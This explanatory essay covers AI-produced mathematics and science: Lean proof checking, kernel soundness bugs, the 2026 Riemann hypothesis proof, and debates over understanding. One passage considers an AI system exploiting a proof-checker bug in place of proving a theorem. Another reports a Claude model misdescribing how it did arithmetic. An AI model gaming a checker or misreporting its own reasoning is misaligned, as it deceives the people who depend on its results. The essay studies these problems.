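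The mathematics of 2026 fits this view well. AI also produces a great deal in fields where results are hard to check, but there it is harder to judge how good the output is. Torres describes thousands of AI agents that analysed a map of how switching off genes affects brain cells, finishing in minutes what the researchers estimated would take people months. Experts who did not know the source preferred these agents' interpretations to those of a single agent. Their preference is some evidence of quality, but confirming what a gene does still takes experiments.

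The main reply to Wei is that AI can also reduce the work of checking. It already has in mathematics, where Torres reports that Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a checkable form in 30 hours, down from 11 days in September. In the laboratory, better experimental design helps. A-Lab recorded the reactions it observed and skipped recipes that would only repeat them, which cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80% in some cases. Di Gianluca and colleagues also report predictions from a model that uses only a compound's formula to estimate how likely the compound is to be disordered. The model gave a probability above 50% to nine of the ten compounds that formed disordered versions, and 20% or less to the three clearly new ones. Chemists could have skipped many of the failures by consulting the model first.

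Better instruments may bring a similar gain, though not always immediately. A blood test that detected returning cancer months before a scan could shorten trials, but its result would be a new surrogate endpoint, so researchers would first have to show that it predicts survival.

Speeding up the work doesn't remove the waiting. If a check takes 20 days of work and ten of waiting, making the work ten times faster cuts the total from 30 days to 12. For a trial that takes one year of work and five of waiting, the same speedup only cuts the total from six years to 5.1.

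Wei's view predicts a widening gap, with mathematics and software pulling ahead while chemistry and medicine accumulate untested candidates. If the reply is right, laboratory fields should start to catch up as the cost of each confirmed result falls. Counting the new materials that independent chemists confirm each year would test these predictions better than counting the experiments that robots run, because A-Lab ran 353 and chemists still argued about what it had made. For survival trials and long-run social effects, even the reply gives little reason to expect much faster checking, though larger trials and well-tested surrogates can save time.

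## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Anyone with a computer can confirm a counterexample like the one to the Jacobian conjecture, but most theorems need a long argument. A proof assistant makes even a very long argument easy to check if a person or an AI system has written out every step in a formal language. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies often announced theorems and said that Lean had checked the proofs. How far readers can rely on such a statement depends on exactly what the software checked and whether people examined the rest.

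### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof starts from axioms, which the system accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second is a version of the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third makes objects equal within a construction that groups them as the same. Beyond these, a proof may use only definitions, built-in rules of logic and theorems that Lean has already checked.

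Suppose a student wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number *n* is defined as even if there is some *k* with *n* = *k* + *k*. The formal statement is that for all *m* and *n*, if both are even, then *m* + *n* is even. In the proof, the student takes numbers *a* and *b* with *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*, and gives *a* + *b* as the required *k*. The student then uses earlier theorems about addition to show that (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) equals (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b*). If the student had given *a* instead, the two sides would not be equal in general, and Lean would reject the proof.

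The student would write a few short instructions, and Lean's outer layers would expand them into a complete proof. The kernel, a comparatively small program, would then check every step. Mistakes in the outer layers should do no harm, and it should not matter who wrote the proof, because the kernel ought to reject any bad step.

New proofs can also cite old ones. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and its main library, Mathlib, now has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

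### Autoformalization

Until recently people had to translate ordinary proofs into formal ones by hand. Thomas Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, which took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Autoformalization hands this translation to AI. Hales lists several milestones from 2026:

- In January Josef Urban reported that AI had formalized large parts of a topology textbook in two weeks, in 130,000 lines.
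- In March the company Math Inc. announced a formal proof of the best sphere packing in 24 dimensions, in about 500,000 lines that people later cut to about 200,000.
- In September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude had written in 11 days and 13 million lines.

The Fermat project produced more than a million lines of code a day, while the Kepler project averaged 25,000 lines per person per year. AI-written code is often much longer than necessary, so this comparison exaggerates the gain, but it is still enormous.

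Experienced formalizers are more impressed by the speed than by the results. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, point out that nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem or the sphere-packing results. A formal version was therefore valuable mainly if mathematicians could build on it. The people already formalizing sphere packing in eight dimensions found it more trouble to clean up the AI's code than to start again, though they used AI for the new version too.

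By contrast, the same article describes the written proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result as mostly incomprehensible, so the Lean code is the main reason to believe the theorem. Machine checking adds most when people can't easily judge the written argument, but that is also when they are least likely to notice a mistake in the formal version.

### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

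Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), eight days before the announcement of the Riemann proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

To illustrate the first, Buzzard wrote a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard's version looks similar but covers all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, which in Lean include 0. It is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it doesn't require a proof to do so, but any attempt to prove it would fail.

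That mistake is fairly safe, since it makes the statement impossible to prove. Misstating a theorem in a way that makes it too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open, holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately replaced the condition that the two primes add up to the target with the condition that their sum minus the target equals 0. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore passed for a target of 20, because 6 − 20 counts as 0, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement was true. An ordinary calculation on 999,998 even numbers showed that 3 + 3 was the wrong answer for every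 one except 6.

A Lean expert can usually find such a mistake when the statement is short. But a statement uses definitions, which use other definitions, and Mathlib does not yet contain all of them. Xena describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. Another example is the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library define the groups on the list. Many of these lines concern the 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

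Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that these definitions are right. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But this argument doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it let extra groups onto the list. That would make the theorem easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

Some papers come with Lean code that never states their main theorem. Buzzard found this in around 38, or 13%, of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every paper's main theorem, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" on the list could easily assume that it did. Buzzard suspects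 that OpenAI published while some formalizations were unfinished. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code.

### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Compiling means running the source code through Lean to check whether it produces a complete proof without errors. For most projects this takes one command. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. He had put the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in principle delete files.

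Code can compile without proving what its last line appears to state. An author may mark a gap in the proof with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning. They may also add an axiom that assumes the theorem, or redefine a familiar term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which also reveals gaps left with "sorry". Redefinitions are harder to find in a library of millions of lines.

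A tool called comparator deals with all three. Someone who did not write the proof prepares a short file that contains only the intended statement and uses only Mathlib. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem has the same statement, including every definition it depends on, and that its proof uses only permitted axioms. The Lean reference manual recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, which it says includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. But comparator can't check whether the short file states the theorem people have in mind, so someone still has to read that file.

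### Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language, both accepted the disproof even though it was wrong.

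*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to how the kernel handled certain definitions that refer to themselves, such as a tree defined as a list of smaller trees. The kernel first rewrote such a definition in a simpler form, and any parameter that nothing else used disappeared before the kernel had checked it. An attacker could hide a malformed expression in such a parameter and get the kernel to accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

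Nanoda did check that parameter, but it missed the malformed expression because of an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week earlier, but the Collatz proof had passed an older version. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was a port of the kernel's. Checkers can therefore catch each other's mistakes, but only if they are written independently and kept up to date. According to the July release notes of Lean (2026), the exploit also worked on proofs checked with Comparator.

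An AI system that specialises in cybersecurity later found several other mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught, and the September release of Lean (2026) fixed three more found with AI. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, concluded that checkers needed proofs of their own. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how he supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. A related program, con-ron, uses the same method in a different programming language, so a fault in one language's compiler is unlikely to affect both. Since October, a single command can run a proof through con-leche, con-ron, nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

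### Hales and the sceptics

Hales defends Lean partly on theoretical grounds. Most mathematicians learn to base their subject on set theory, but Lean's logic is a form of type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced to avoid the paradoxes of early set theory. In 1997, Benjamin Werner showed how to translate between set theory and a type theory closely related to Lean's, if one also assumes that certain very large infinite sets exist. A contradiction in that type theory would then be a contradiction in set theory too, and would affect far more of mathematics than the proofs checked in Lean.

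This argument is about the logic, but the Collatz bug was in the program. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) argues that Lean's design makes such bugs more likely because its kernel does too much. Lean builds recursive definitions into the kernel. Isabelle, a rival proof assistant that Paulson created, derives them outside its kernel from a few simple axioms, so mistakes in handling them can't lead to contradictions. Paulson grants that Isabelle has had bugs too, though fewer than some other systems.

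Paulson also doubts that independent checkers are worth the effort. They need a complete record of the proof, which can be huge, and he knew of no case of one catching an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught the other kernel bugs that the cybersecurity system had found. This weakens Paulson's point, although the bugs came from a deliberate search and nobody had used them in a proof that others believed.

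Con-leche answers more of the objection, since its proof covers both the program's method and the logic behind it. Some circularity remains because the official Lean kernel checked that proof. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. The compiler and supporting software that turn con-leche into a working program could also contain bugs. De Moura thinks any remaining faults are most likely there, which is the reason for running con-ron as well.

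An AI system might also look for a bug in the proof checker if that is easier than proving a hard theorem. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, but that is one developer's experience, and the incentive will grow as people ask for harder proofs. It is probably sensible to treat acceptance by one kernel as strong evidence and acceptance by several unrelated kernels as close to conclusive.

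### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof that Alpöge released on 20 November, without a paper, was a severe test of all this. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a written version drafted with Claude had run past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge chose not to publish it. He also acknowledged that he had not mastered large parts of the argument. The Lean code ran to 17 million lines in 175,187 files and contained no comments.

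The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was short and already in Mathlib. The hypothesis concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function, ζ, equals zero. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In words, Mathlib's version is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The negative even numbers are excluded because ζ is zero there, so the statement would be false without that exception.

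The formal statement makes an exception for 1 because mathematicians leave ζ(1) undefined, while every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction gives ζ(1) a meaningless value of about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that David Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis had no exception for 1, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the meaningless value had been 0, that first version would have been false however the primes behave. Because it isn't 0, the exception makes no difference. Experts had settled this before anyone had a proof, which is a good time to examine a statement because nobody yet has a stake in its wording.

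Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran checks through the first day and published the results as they came in. The table follows Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

| Finished on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Run every file through Lean's own kernel | All accepted |
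| 19:05 | nanoda on the whole exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche on the whole exported proof | Accepted after about 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche's comparison with the intended statements | All five theorems match |
| About 21:55 | lean4lean on every file | All accepted, five after a rerun with a higher limit on steps |

The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one of the definitions in the proof. The exported proof was 62 gigabytes, which supports Paulson's complaint about size, but people could not have run so many different checkers without it.

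On 21 November Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished a separate set of checks, which also found no errors. Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records them. He and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run their checks, and Claude had also written con-leche. Someone who distrusts a model's part in checking its own work can give more weight to nanoda and lean4lean, which predate con-leche and began as human projects.

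That afternoon the Lean and Mathlib communities announced "full confidence" in the proof and certified that it met all four of Buzzard's criteria. They relied on Mathlib's statement of the theorem, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and all obtained the same exported proof. Comparator and con-leche had each confirmed that the theorem proved was the one stated in Mathlib, and several kernels had accepted the proof. The kernels checked an inert export, so malicious code in the source files could not have interfered with the check.

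No checker rejected the proof, but a few slow checks were still running on the morning of 22 November. Maier reports that the official kernel had not finished checking the full export, although the communities' statement lists that kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. This discrepancy matters little to the verdict because the kernel had already accepted every file separately.

The certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge also released theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Their formal statements were written for the release, so they lacked the years of scrutiny that Mathlib's definition had received. Artificial Wasteland removed their conditions one at a time to see what each excluded, and the statements passed this examination as written. Two of them apply only where the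 real part of *s* is greater than 0. Without that condition they would be false, because some of these functions have zeros where the real part is exactly 0.

### When the formal and written proofs differ

The Riemann release had no written proof that could differ from the formal one. Most AI results come with both, and the two can differ even though readers tend to assume that one is a translation of the other. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that this can happen even in school algebra. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted this valid proof of a true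 theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

The usual procedure for formalizing a proof encourages departures from the written version. A model drafts a formal proof using the written one as a guide, Lean reports errors, and the model revises until Lean accepts the proof. Nothing in this process rewards staying close to the original. If the written argument contains a mistake, the model has to depart from that argument to succeed.

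Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5 because it sums a different infinite series. A bound on the effect of pressure and the argument for it also differ. They conclude that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so verifying the Lean proof does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. They do not claim that the written proof contains an error.

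This discrepancy doesn't affect the theorem. The functions in the lemma have derivatives of every order, so the weaker version, which requires one more derivative, still applies, and Lean accepted the whole argument with it. But mathematicians who later use the paper's version of the lemma may wrongly believe that Lean has checked it. Avigad and colleagues report that many of the paired proofs in OpenAI's October release also diverge, some significantly.

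Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. This result concerns the worst case, and most papers are far from it. In their study, ChatGPT took about three minutes to point out each of the two Navier–Stokes differences, although confirming them by hand was slow. Authors could reduce the problem by listing which lemmas Lean has checked exactly as written.

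### What people still have to check

People have very little left to read in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a rewritten proof whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Under its instructions, readers examine the statements and the list of axioms, about 24 lines in all, and then run the checks. Those lines use Mathlib's definitions, and the new edition uses a different version of Mathlib from the original. Sutherland found that some of the underlying definitions had changed and noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

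Other results leave people much more to check. Somebody has to read the thousands of lines that define the finite simple groups, and referees of a paper with Lean code have to work out which of the paper's claims the code covers. Larger projects may also be too big for the checkers to handle. De Moura mentions a project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and warns that the current way of running external kernels will not scale that far.

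A formal proof also can't show that its assumptions describe the world. OpenAI's theorem is about solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, and physicists would need experiments to test how well those equations describe a real fluid under such extreme conditions. In the sleeping drug trial, Lean could verify the formula for the confidence interval, given assumptions about how the data arose, but the researchers would still have to check the patients' records and find out why 14 people dropped out.

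## Results that are correct but not understood

On 21 November 2026, mathematicians had excellent grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody could fully explain why it was true. Fukui recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) that Levent Alpöge had published only a four-page note alongside the code. The note described an older method he had set out to adapt, but no one had yet written out the argument for human readers.

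A person has a justified belief in a result if they have good grounds for thinking it true. To understand it, they must also be able to explain why it holds, adapt the idea to other problems and extend it. For example, if you add up the odd numbers in order, every total is a square: 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Someone who has only seen a proof assistant accept this theorem can be as sure of it as someone who understands it, and can safely conclude that the first 1,000 odd numbers add up to 1,000,000. Someone who understands it can also picture each odd number as an L-shaped strip of tiles that enlarges one square into the next. That picture, which the first person lacks, might lead them to ask how many small cubes it takes to enlarge one cube into the next. Starting from a single cube, the added layers contain 7, 19 and 37 small cubes, which brings the total to 64, or 4³.

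If justified belief is enough for knowledge, scientists collectively knew something in November that no person understood. Long proofs had come close to this before. The original classification of the finite simple groups filled hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and according to Fukui no referee ever read all of it. But each article had at least one author who presumably understood it, whereas there may have been nobody who understood large parts of the Riemann proof.

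### The argument that understanding is required

Several mathematicians and philosophers think that a result in this condition is unfinished, or not really proved. Their argument has four premises:

- Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, doubting, rewording and using it.
- They want proofs mainly for the understanding they give.
- A proof should let experts check the reasons for themselves, without taking anyone's word.
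- A proof that nobody can follow does none of this.

The social view of proof comes from *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), which argued against attempts to prove computer programs correct by comparing them with mathematics. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and then publishes it. Readers put the theorem in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, and they grow more confident in it as it holds up. De Millo and colleagues thought that formal verifications of programs were too long and tedious to go through this process, so people could only believe them blindly or not at all.

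Thurston (1994) held in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the purpose of mathematicians' work is to produce human understanding rather than a stock of theorems. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use, and think a real solution has to be both. They also argue, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), that a proof gives its readers reasons that do not depend on anyone's testimony. They grant that mathematicians in practice trust each other for tools from outside their own specialities, so this independence from testimony is more an ideal than a description of how mathematicians usually work.

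DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the 1979 argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. They object that formal statements can be wrong and that proof checkers have bugs. They also argue that even if the statement and the software were perfect, an unreadable proof would be effectively useless, because no student could learn a new way of thinking from it.

The argument is most convincing when it rests on what readers contribute to a result. Readers find errors, as Nick Katz did in 1993 when his questions exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They also make results useful. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing in the 1960s, it was so unfamiliar that hardly anyone understood his proof. Other mathematicians connected it with ideas they already knew and generalised it, and by 1979 graduate students were learning it routinely.

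Readers are not very reliable at finding errors, however. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese team who announced contradictory results about the same object. The teams exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Fukui recalls that Vladimir Voevodsky found an error in one of his own papers years after publication, and that the error had remained because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Software now checks the steps of a formal proof better than readers do, but somebody still has to read the statement being proved.

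The point about usefulness is harder to answer. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a machine produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover the ideas in Wiles's proof that are now central to much of number theory.

### The four colour theorem

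Mathematicians accepted a proof of the four colour theorem fifty years ago, although nobody can follow it in full, so they have had time to see the consequences. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Alfred Kempe published an earlier proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. But because people understood Kempe's idea, Heawood could adapt it to prove that five colours are enough, and later work on four colours also built on it.

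In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer confirmed that if a certain smaller map could be coloured with four colours, so could the whole map. Every smaller map can be coloured with four colours, so the whole map can be too, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five.

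Appel and Haken wrote that a reader of their proof of the four-color theorem faced 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche, as quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). The computer had run for about 1,200 hours. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematics had become partly empirical, because believing the theorem meant trusting a machine much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Paul Erdős would have preferred a proof without a computer but accepted this one because "beggars cannot be choosers", according to *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014).

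Thurston thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with doubts about the theorem and mostly reflected a wish to understand it. He was probably right about many mathematicians, but some did have doubts. Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler computer proof in 1997, partly because they had found the original too hard to check. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that the proof assistant Coq could check, which settled most people's remaining doubts about its correctness.

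According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), nobody had yet found a proof of the four colour theorem that a person could check without a computer. Mathematicians understand the strategy of reducing the problem to a finite list of arrangements, and they have used similar methods on other colouring problems. But they have no reason why every arrangement on the list works, other than that the computer tried them all. There may be no better reason. The mathematician Ian Stewart warned that it is probably naive to expect every provable theorem to have an intellectually satisfying proof.

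### Whether reliability is enough

Most people who use a theorem never read its proof, so they mainly need to know that it is true. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to be right if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge's proof removes that condition, and someone who runs the test benefits without understanding the proof. The benefit is modest because a slower test that needs no such assumption has existed since 2002.

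DeMillo and Lipton reply that mathematicians do not go through the literature removing "if" clauses, because a theorem that assumes the Riemann hypothesis is valid whether or not the hypothesis is true. This is fair for a mathematician who wants the ideas in the theorem, but someone using Miller's test wants to know whether a particular number is prime.

Outside mathematics, people also rely on things they don't understand. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and patients would have gained nothing by waiting for an explanation of how the drugs cause unconsciousness, which researchers still disagree about.

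Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, objects that usefulness can't be fully separated from understanding, because people who lack understanding often don't know which question they need answered, and a correct answer to the wrong question doesn't help them. Reliable answers are therefore enough for someone who already has the right question, but the field needs understanding to find its next question.

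This also explains how a wrong proof can be more valuable than a correct one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians. Kempe's failed proof fits their view well, and so do some recent elliptic curves, which are equations that number theorists rank by how many independent solutions they have. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) cites Peter Scholze's observation that the record curve of rank 29 came with a geometric explanation, while the newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came only as equations. Scholze thought mathematicians had learned nothing from the new records.

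Mathematicians were praising understanding before AI started proving hard theorems. De Millo and colleagues did so in 1979, and Thurston did in 1994. Critics who suspect that the praise began only once AI could prove such theorems are therefore wrong about the timing, but they are right that mathematicians have usually given the credit to whoever proved a theorem first.

An explanation can also come later, as it did with forcing, but an opaque proof may remove the motive to look for one. Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, gives a small example from before AI. He announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk but never wrote up the proof, and he believes his claim removed anyone else's reason to write one. However, mathematicians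 highly valued the elementary proof of the prime number theorem that Erdős and Atle Selberg found half a century after the theorem was first proved. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, would protect the motive by giving good explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have received.

### Tao's ordering

On 20 November 2026, Tao listed three new AI-assisted results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), starting with the one that people had "digested" best:

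1. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a human-readable proof that a solution can break down in finite time.
2. Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. The paper was technically readable and experts could recognise the strategy, but it still needed a proper write-up.
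3. The generalized Riemann hypothesis had only an enormous Lean proof, and people were just beginning to work out its strategy.

The three results are ordered by how much work people still had to do before they could teach or adapt the proofs. All three came with Lean proofs, so the order indicates little about how certain they are.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes five stages that a result goes through. Someone proves it, checks it and explains it clearly, then other mathematicians accept and absorb it, and it enters the field's standard theory. AI speeds up the early stages most, so he expects unexplained proofs to pile up. He would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if software has verified it, and would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

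By that rule, Alpöge's proof was not ready for publication, which seems right for a journal article. But that would be a bad reason to keep the code private, because other people needed the code to start shortening and explaining the proof.

### Accurate predictions without a mechanism

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known example in the laboratory sciences of a system that gives reliable results without explaining them. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, amino acids. In a 2020 competition, the organisers withheld the measured shapes until the predictions were in, and AlphaFold was about as accurate as laboratory methods for roughly two thirds of the proteins. Biologists therefore had good reason to believe many of its predictions. But AlphaFold learned from known structures and related sequences, and predicting a protein's final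 shape does not explain how the chain folds into it.

Not knowing the mechanism behind a result matters most when conditions change. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested such a case in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025). They took an enzyme that holds the small molecule ATP in a pocket and replaced the amino acids around the pocket with glycine, which is too small to hold ATP in the same way. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still placed ATP in the pocket. The programs had apparently learned where ATP usually goes without learning enough about what keeps it there. The researchers didn't test the altered proteins in a laboratory, but a chemist who understood the binding would have known to doubt the prediction.

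Opaque predictions can still help people understand other things. Even if AlphaFold does not explain how a protein folds, a biologist can use the shape it predicts to work out why a mutation disables the protein and causes a disease. The biologist can then test that explanation.

### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist Molly Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists who use AI may produce more while understanding less, and may not notice. Scientists might believe they understand a phenomenon because a model predicts it. They might also think they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, or assume a model is neutral when it reflects its makers' choices.

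Messeri and Crockett's argument draws partly on older psychology. In experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, and lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices work. Messeri and Crockett did not test whether AI leads scientists to overestimate their understanding in this way.

Later studies have tested parts of the argument. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI use was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics. This fits the worry about unexplored hypotheses. The finding doesn't show whether the scientists overestimated how much ground they were covering, and the range may be narrower simply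 because AI spread first in fields with plenty of data.

Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measured overconfidence directly in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* by having 246 people answer 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test with ChatGPT's help. The participants got about three more questions right than people usually do without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four. The study did not test scientists judging their own research, so the evidence for Messeri and Crockett's central claim is still indirect.

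### Whether AI can supply the explanation

If AI can find a proof, it may also be able to explain it. The compact edition of the Riemann proof was a start, but a person reading one line a minute would need about 1,270 hours to finish it. Fukui also describes a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function, which reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses but does not prove them. AI agents had also written a part-by-part reading of the compact edition, though no human had refereed it. Progress has been fast, but no one could yet learn the whole argument from these texts.

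Tao finds that AI-written mathematics often covers trivial steps at length and new ones too quickly. Better models may fix this, but he also worries about explanations that are too smooth. Human authors tend to leave traces of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Without them, readers can find a text easy to read but still struggle to learn from it.

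A fluent explanation can also be false even when the answer is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. It combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. Carrying the one explains why the sum is 95, but it isn't what the model did. The reverse can be more harmful in research, where a model might honestly report how it found a proof but misidentify the idea that makes the proof work.

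Tutoring has a similar problem, since learners' feeling that they have understood something is poor evidence that they have. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help removed most of the harm, though those students did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI. The models are now old, but testing what people can do without AI is still a good way to check whether they have understood.

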